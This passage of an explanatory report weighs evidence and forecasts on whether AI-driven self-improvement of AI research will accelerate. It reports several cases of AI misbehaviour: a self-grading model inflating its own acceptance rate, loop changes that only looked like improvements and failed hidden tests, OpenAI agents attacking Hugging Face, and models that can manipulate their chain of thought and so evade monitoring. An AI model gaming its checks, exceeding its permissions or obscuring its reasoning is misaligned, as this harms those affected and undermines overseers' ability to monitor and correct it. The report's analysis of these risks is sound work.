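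*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates how much of the recent growth in effective compute depends on spending. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Multiplied together, these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3). The same total gain would then take about 1.6 times as long, and longer still if algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs.

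Investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. From $1 trillion a year, three more years at that rate would bring it to more than $15 trillion, about half the annual output of the United States. AI would have to make the economy much larger to pay for this. That could happen, but AI would have to be broadly useful to customers, not just good at AI research.

Local opposition can also delay data centres that a company has the money to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that residents' objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. This is small compared with almost $1 trillion of spending a year, so it is better evidence of a growing political obstacle than of a binding limit on chips.

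### Running short of data

Better algorithms and more chips may not help much if a model has nothing new to learn from. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of the progress credited to algorithms is really progress in data, a view that Cunningham and colleagues list among the best arguments against acceleration. For example, developers get better results by filtering poor text out of the web pages they train on, but this probably helps only once, since they can't remove the same text again.

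Estimates differ on how much data quality matters. Gundlach and colleagues describe a comparison in which the creators of one carefully filtered dataset reported a tenfold gain in training efficiency, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. *Algorithmic progress in language models* argues that most improvements let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

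Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate through experience in simulations and the real world. This already works well in programming and mathematics, but it is harder in subjects like management, where a mistake may take years to show and people may never agree that it was a mistake.

Developers can ease part of the data limit by paying for chips to generate examples or experts to write them, but they can't buy a second internet's worth of human writing. A shortage of data seems more likely to make AI's progress uneven than to stop the loop, because AI research includes many problems whose solutions software can check.

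### Training runs that take months

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days to train on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Extra chips can shorten a run only up to a point, because the model's updates have to happen in order.

Suppose each new model takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9, which is about three times as fast. Even if research took no time, the three months of training would keep the cycle from being more than four times as fast. This limit would prevent the infinite series of ever-shorter rounds that Yudkowsky described, but it wouldn't stop each new model from being better than the last.

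The laboratory doesn't have to train a new model from scratch in every round. It can rewrite the harness, as AIDE² did in eight days, or change only the post-training. It can also use better algorithms to get an equally good model from a shorter run, though companies have usually used them to get a better model instead. Still, companies seem willing to give up some capability to finish sooner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, probably because a larger effort would have taken more time when competition was strong.

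### The cost of checking

Each round of improvement also has to include a test of whether the new version is better. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this overhead for agents that learn from their own work while the underlying language model stays the same. The agents did a series of tasks in order, with chances to improve along the way. The "tax" is the number of tokens (pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that an agent uses to improve itself instead of doing its tasks.

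Three of the methods create new versions of an agent and test them by rerunning recent tasks. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the agent's harness, while EvoSkill builds a library of reusable instructions. This testing accounted for 74.8 per cent of the improvement cost for Meta-Harness, 78.1 per cent for EvoSkill and 93.6 per cent for RRSI. Even if generating the changes cost nothing, RRSI's improvement cost would fall by only 6.4 per cent.

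Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the agent looks at any failures and updates one short page of notes, without testing whether the notes help. These are the results for one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 89 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer:

| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 million |
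| Short notes | 78.7% | 215 million |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 million |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 million |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 million |

The notes solved only one more task than Meta-Harness, so they weren't clearly better, but they used far fewer tokens. Across two language models and two sets of tasks, the notes matched or beat all three elaborate methods on accuracy and used 65.6 to 71.0 per cent fewer total tokens on average. In the test above, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck old versions of itself and only 182 million to do the tasks.

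A longer series of tasks might have favoured the elaborate methods. Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with notes, not counting the tokens it used for improvement. If it stopped searching after these 89 tasks and kept that advantage, its total token use would match that of the agent with notes after about 1,700 tasks in all. A company with millions of users would reach that number almost immediately.

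Token counts also overstate the cost in money. For Meta-Harness and EvoSkill, about 98 per cent of the tokens in the tax were input, and an agent may read much of that input repeatedly. OpenAI gives a 90 per cent discount on input that its newer models have recently stored.

Some loops are designed to need less testing. Huxiu describes ELITE, in which an agent tries several changes to its own code, reads the results and combines the compatible parts, without running each version on a full set of tasks. This raised its score on a software repair test from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent but took about 8.8 times as long. People still had to run the full test at the end to find out whether ELITE's method had worked. Skipping checks is also riskier when a loop rewards high scores. In AIDE², hidden tests rejected many changes that had looked like improvements.

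Human review limits the speed of the loop because it takes people's time, while automated checks use computing power, which money can buy. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of proposed changes go through with little human interaction. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing other people's code would need a full working day to review eight times as much at the same speed.

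Companies can let AI do more of the reviewing and ask people to check only the riskiest changes. This would make the loop faster, but AI reviewers built on different models can still miss the same mistakes. A company that removes people from the review before it has good automatic checks may have to spend the time it saved fixing mistakes.

### When AI speeds up only one part

AI may help a great deal with one part of the work and hardly at all with another. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

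1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. Suppose a company spends 50 units of compute generating data for a model and 50 units training it. If A is 1 at the start, A₁ and A₂ are both 2. AI then keeps doubling the efficiency of training, but data generation stays the same:

| A₂ | Compute for data | Compute for training | Overall efficiency, A | Gain from the last doubling |
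|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | – |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 50 | 12.5 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 50 | 6.25 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 50 | 3.1 | 1.88 | 6% |
| No limit | 50 | 0 | 2.00 | – |

Overall efficiency can at most double, but progress may still speed up for a while. If the first doubling of A₂ takes 12 months, the second six and the third three, overall efficiency rises by 0.028 a month during the first doubling, 0.044 during the second and 0.059 during the third. After those 21 months, it could rise by only another 12.5 per cent.

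The same could happen in research as a whole if agents quickly take over programming and experiments but improve more slowly at research judgement. Fast progress in what agents can already do is therefore weak evidence that the loop will continue. Progress in the slowest necessary part of the work would be better evidence.

This kind of stall would last only as long as nobody improved the slow part, and a company that had made training almost free would put its researchers and chips on data generation. If people doubled the efficiency of data generation every two years, overall efficiency would eventually double at the same rate. Progress would continue at a pace set by people, and the loop would start again only if AI sped up the slow part too.

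### Hard ceilings on efficiency

Some limits on improvement are easy to identify, such as a chip's maximum speed, which caps how fast a kernel can run. Others are unknown, including the limit on training efficiency. According to a figure used by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The best possible method is therefore at least about 700 times more efficient than the methods of 2019, but nobody knows how much improvement is left.

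Genewein and colleagues expect growth near such limits to follow an S-curve, which rises faster and faster before levelling off. A common version is

growth rate = g(1 − A/M)

where g is the growth rate far from the ceiling and M is the ceiling itself. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, growth is 99 per cent as fast as it would be without one. At 50 per cent it is half as fast, and at 90 per cent a tenth as fast. Several years of steady growth therefore say little about how close the ceiling is, because the slowdown becomes obvious only after A has covered a large part of the distance.

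When one part of an AI system reaches its limit, companies can improve another. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* attributes lower costs to improvements in the models, the software that runs them and the harness. Terra matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. If all three parts reached their limits, the software loop would end, and more revenue could not raise those limits. Revenue could still pay for more chips, so AI could keep improving through larger models.

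### Whether a "self" is doing the improving

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the idea of a closed loop and asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. Training on problems that software can check explains why models improve at programming and mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they improve at everything else needed to build better AI. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker, where the system amplifies its own output until only noise is left. Agents that are copies of one model may all try similar things, so a loop needs variety and some outside signal to correct it.

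A self-improvement loop can't rely on a model's own assessment of its work. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, a model that graded its own answers accepted more of them without answering more questions correctly. Such loops need tests that they can't influence and that measure something people care about.

A loop can sustain its own acceleration while relying on outside inputs, as long as those inputs don't have to grow. A laboratory could therefore always need electricity, new data and people to write its tests. The "self" in self-improvement would then be the whole laboratory rather than a single model. If each round needed more people than the last to supply ideas and corrections, the loop would not be self-sustaining.

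Salvaggio also cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, before the papers were public. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents could do the engineering, but they used feedback poorly and kept following approaches that had clearly failed. This is good evidence that those agents could not yet run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because developers can train later models to detect when an approach has failed, and people in the laboratory can step in when the models miss it.

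## Where do forecasters now think it leads?

Forecasters disagree about whether any of these limits will take effect before AI can do the research alone. In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible outcomes. AI could stall near its current level, it could do most of the research while people still chose the direction, or it could design and build its own successors. Anthropic thinks people will probably keep choosing the direction, at least at first. Several forecasters see a substantial chance that AI will build its own successors by the end of 2028. Panels of outside experts have mostly been more cautious, though AI progress has already outpaced some of their forecasts.

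### The trend stalls

Anthropic accepts that the several years of fast growth in its own graphs may be the early part of an S-curve, and suggests two main reasons growth could slow. More data and computing power might not give AI systems the judgement that makes a great researcher better than a competent one, so further progress could require a new idea as important as the Transformer. Or the world might not produce chips and electricity fast enough.

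Anthropic still thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has kept following the same curve. That is good evidence against a stall next month but weaker grounds for ruling one out over several years, because an S-curve looks much like steady growth at first.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of tasks that AI can complete, predicts that growth in these time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027 but not stop. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post predicts a return to slower growth as reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 per cent of its computing power increases it fifty-fold without buying more chips, but after that the share can at most double. The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, still amounts to about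 tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for another reason. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Their argument is compatible with AI continuing to improve, but it is stronger for hospitals or law firms than for AI laboratories, which often use new models before anyone else can.

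### Gains compound while people choose the direction

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. Hours are a loose measure, because an agent can spend a day on something that fails. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to release a system.

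Anthropic argues that gains would compound even if AI never acquired good research judgement. If choosing directions and judging results takes 5 per cent of the work and AI does the rest, people who spent all their time on that 5 per cent could direct up to 20 times as much research as before. Reaching that limit would require enough good ideas and chips. Anthropic already faces similar constraints. Its staff have more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and human code review has become a bottleneck.

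The company suggests that 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By the same arithmetic, the human share of the work would have to fall to 1 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second. A laboratory that needed people for only 0.1 per cent of its research would be very close to not needing them at all.

OpenAI also wants its planned automated researcher to work under human supervision, so building it would not mean that AI could build its successors alone. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. OpenAI now says that it has reached the first goal and is "making strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher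 by March of 2028". However, a target is weaker evidence than a forecast, and OpenAI both defined the first goal and judged whether it had met it.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the research loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they do not rule out that it could become so soon. They add that politics and regulation could still considerably slow the use of the resulting systems.

### AI develops its own successors

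The best-known recent forecast comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote its June essay. In May 2026, he gave "a likely chance (60%+)" that "no-human-involved AI R&D" would happen by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). He later described this as a leading model being able to "autonomously train a successor version of itself". He did not expect it in 2026, and gave it a 30 per cent chance for 2027.

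Clark reasons that most progress in AI comes from routine engineering, much of which agents can now do, so AI could keep improving itself without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them. He also cites PostTrainBench, a small version of the job in his forecast, in which agents train small models to do better on various tests. The best agents scored between 25 and 28 per cent in April, about half the 51 per cent scored by versions of the same models that human researchers had trained.

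Clark did not expect full automation in 2027, mainly because AI had yet to show transformative creativity. AI has since helped solve major open problems in mathematics, so this reason is weaker than it was in May. But nobody can quickly check whether a research programme was worth starting, the way software can check a proof.

Clark thinks that if automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a "fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm". That conclusion would be too strong, because a 60 per cent forecast leaves a 40 per cent chance of a miss, and a shortage of chips, a new law or a company's decision to keep people involved could each cause one. He also expects a smaller model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, which offers an earlier check.

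Others expect automation sooner. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and AI research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". These extrapolations depend heavily on about a year of faster progress at one company, and METR was unsure how large that speed-up was. Mowshowitz takes METR's findings to mean that no known bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this.

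Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress kept accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the case for a runaway loop, in which automated researchers could keep finding better software for the chips they already have. Forethought gives roughly even odds that this would be enough to sustain acceleration. Combined with Clark's 60 per cent chance of full automation by the end of 2028, that implies about a 30 per cent chance that AI research is fully automated by then and can keep accelerating through software alone. This figure is only illustrative, because it combines two groups' guesses.

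*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes both. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In December 2025, the *AI 2027* team published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. But the latest evidence suggests faster progress. Mowshowitz considers METR's result several months ahead of the original scenario, and Cotra thinks that, read naively, it implies earlier dates than the team has projected.

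Many people who take the possibility seriously still reject the earliest dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of what Anthropic calls "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6 per cent. The post credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but criticises the prediction as too vague and the lack of intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

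### What expert panels expect

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on earlier predictions). They gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, tripling that rate would mean three years' progress in one, a thousandfold increase. The sample was small, and METR's 2026 estimate of a twofold speed-up doesn't show whether the forecasts were right, because it covers only one company and uses a different measure.

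In a larger project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ask a standing panel of experts the same kinds of questions over time. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast therefore doesn't show how uncertain the experts are, including those who agree with it.

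Some of the panel's forecasts have proved too slow. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

Another forecast may already have come true. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of when AI will succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours: 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. In the earlier example of a time horizon, the tasks a system could complete with 80 per cent reliability were about a fifth as long as those it could complete with 50 per cent reliability. If the same ratio holds for the latest models, their reported 50 per cent horizon of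 a working week corresponds to about eight hours at 80 per cent.

These misses are good reasons to doubt the panel's slower forecasts for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but weaker reasons to doubt its forecasts for other work. Agents inside OpenAI and Google have reached 80 per cent success only on tasks much shorter than their benchmark scores suggest.

AI researchers as a whole have also moved their forecasts earlier. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered a repeat of the survey by Grace and colleagues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. But they answered before agents could do hours of research work, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

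### Why the same evidence divides experts

*When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The experts there disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or plateau as AI did more of the research. Some observers see the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. CSET warns that new data may not settle the matter, because people start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

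Two assumptions matter a great deal. One is whether research judgement is a skill that AI will learn like any other. Anthropic thinks it may be, and compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models failed at for a time and then learned. The other is whether careful thinking can replace experiments, or computing power will limit progress however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. People who differ on these points could interpret the same results in opposite ways:

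| Possible finding | If AI can learn judgement and chips don't bind | If judgement stays human or chips bind |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do 95% of the work that staff did in 2024 | The last 5% will soon follow | The last 5% now sets the pace |
| Researchers run three times as many experiments, but models improve no faster | The results haven't reached a finished model yet | The extra experiments were not worth much |
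| A laboratory doubles both its chips and its pace of progress | AI researchers found good uses for the new chips | The new chips did most of the work |

METR ran into this problem inside Anthropic. It says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing all of it would have let more people check METR's reasoning, but probably would not have ended the argument.

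Evidence that tested each assumption separately would be more useful. A laboratory could give some teams more agents but no more chips, or compare projects chosen by agents with projects chosen by people. CSET also wants companies to report existing indicators more systematically, since the public now depends on what they choose to release. It recommends preparing for extreme outcomes now, because an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

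### Less time to test each model

If a company starts improving its models twice as fast, it will make as much progress during three months of safety testing as it used to make in six. The tested model will therefore be further behind the company's best when testing ends. Testing models only at release would not be enough either, because companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to CSET.

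One of the main ways to monitor a model, reading its "chain of thought", is also becoming less reliable. Developers check this text, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for signs that the model is pursuing something other than what the user asked for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that some advanced models can manipulate this text or finish complex tasks without producing any (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Unlike a chip shortage, this limit would slow a company only if the company or a government chose to wait.

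Clark worries that small errors could build up when models train their successors. If a method for keeping AI in line with people's intentions is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation and nobody corrects the errors, its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. Anthropic thinks that capable, well-behaved models might find better safety methods than people have. It also thinks that today's rare failures might become more frequent as models build their successors, and says this is one of the things it is least certain about.

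### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees or expects that rate and the cause is plausibly AI's own work on research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

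In August, Anthropic said it had not reached this point but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. METR reviewed the company's reasoning and agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In its filing for its share offering in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had seen only the public evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it.

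The two sides are closer than this suggests, and part of their disagreement is about how to read the rule. By METR's main published measure, progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, and AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. If AI's contribution has to double the earlier pace by itself, it falls short, because 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which brings the pace to only about 1.7 times the earlier rate. If the overall pace has to double and AI only has to be the main cause, 1.9 is nearly enough. The policy, as Cotra describes it, fits the second reading better. The baseline matters too, because METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher.

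METR also judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In May, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Proposals to slow down

Anthropic wants developers worldwide to be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI so that society and safety research can keep up. It expects that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A coordinated pause would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that countries have built verification systems for other technologies, but that these took decades.

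The proposal came about a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, and some observers wondered whether the warning was partly hype, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). In February, the company had also dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". That is consistent with supporting only a joint pause, but a promise to stop when everyone else does requires very little of Anthropic unless the others agree.

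OpenAI has provided rare data on what happens when a company restricts its own work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It then added security restrictions to one of them, Astra. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59.2 per cent less computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. A pause that covers only the most advanced model may therefore shift research to other models without reducing it much.

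Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He wants the companies' current safety policies to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. He also says the best argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. OpenAI also wants a law requiring companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

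On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A rule that people must stay in control would conflict with letting AI build its successors entirely alone. It might not slow a laboratory where agents do 99 per cent of the research and people approve the results, depending on how closely those people had to check the work.
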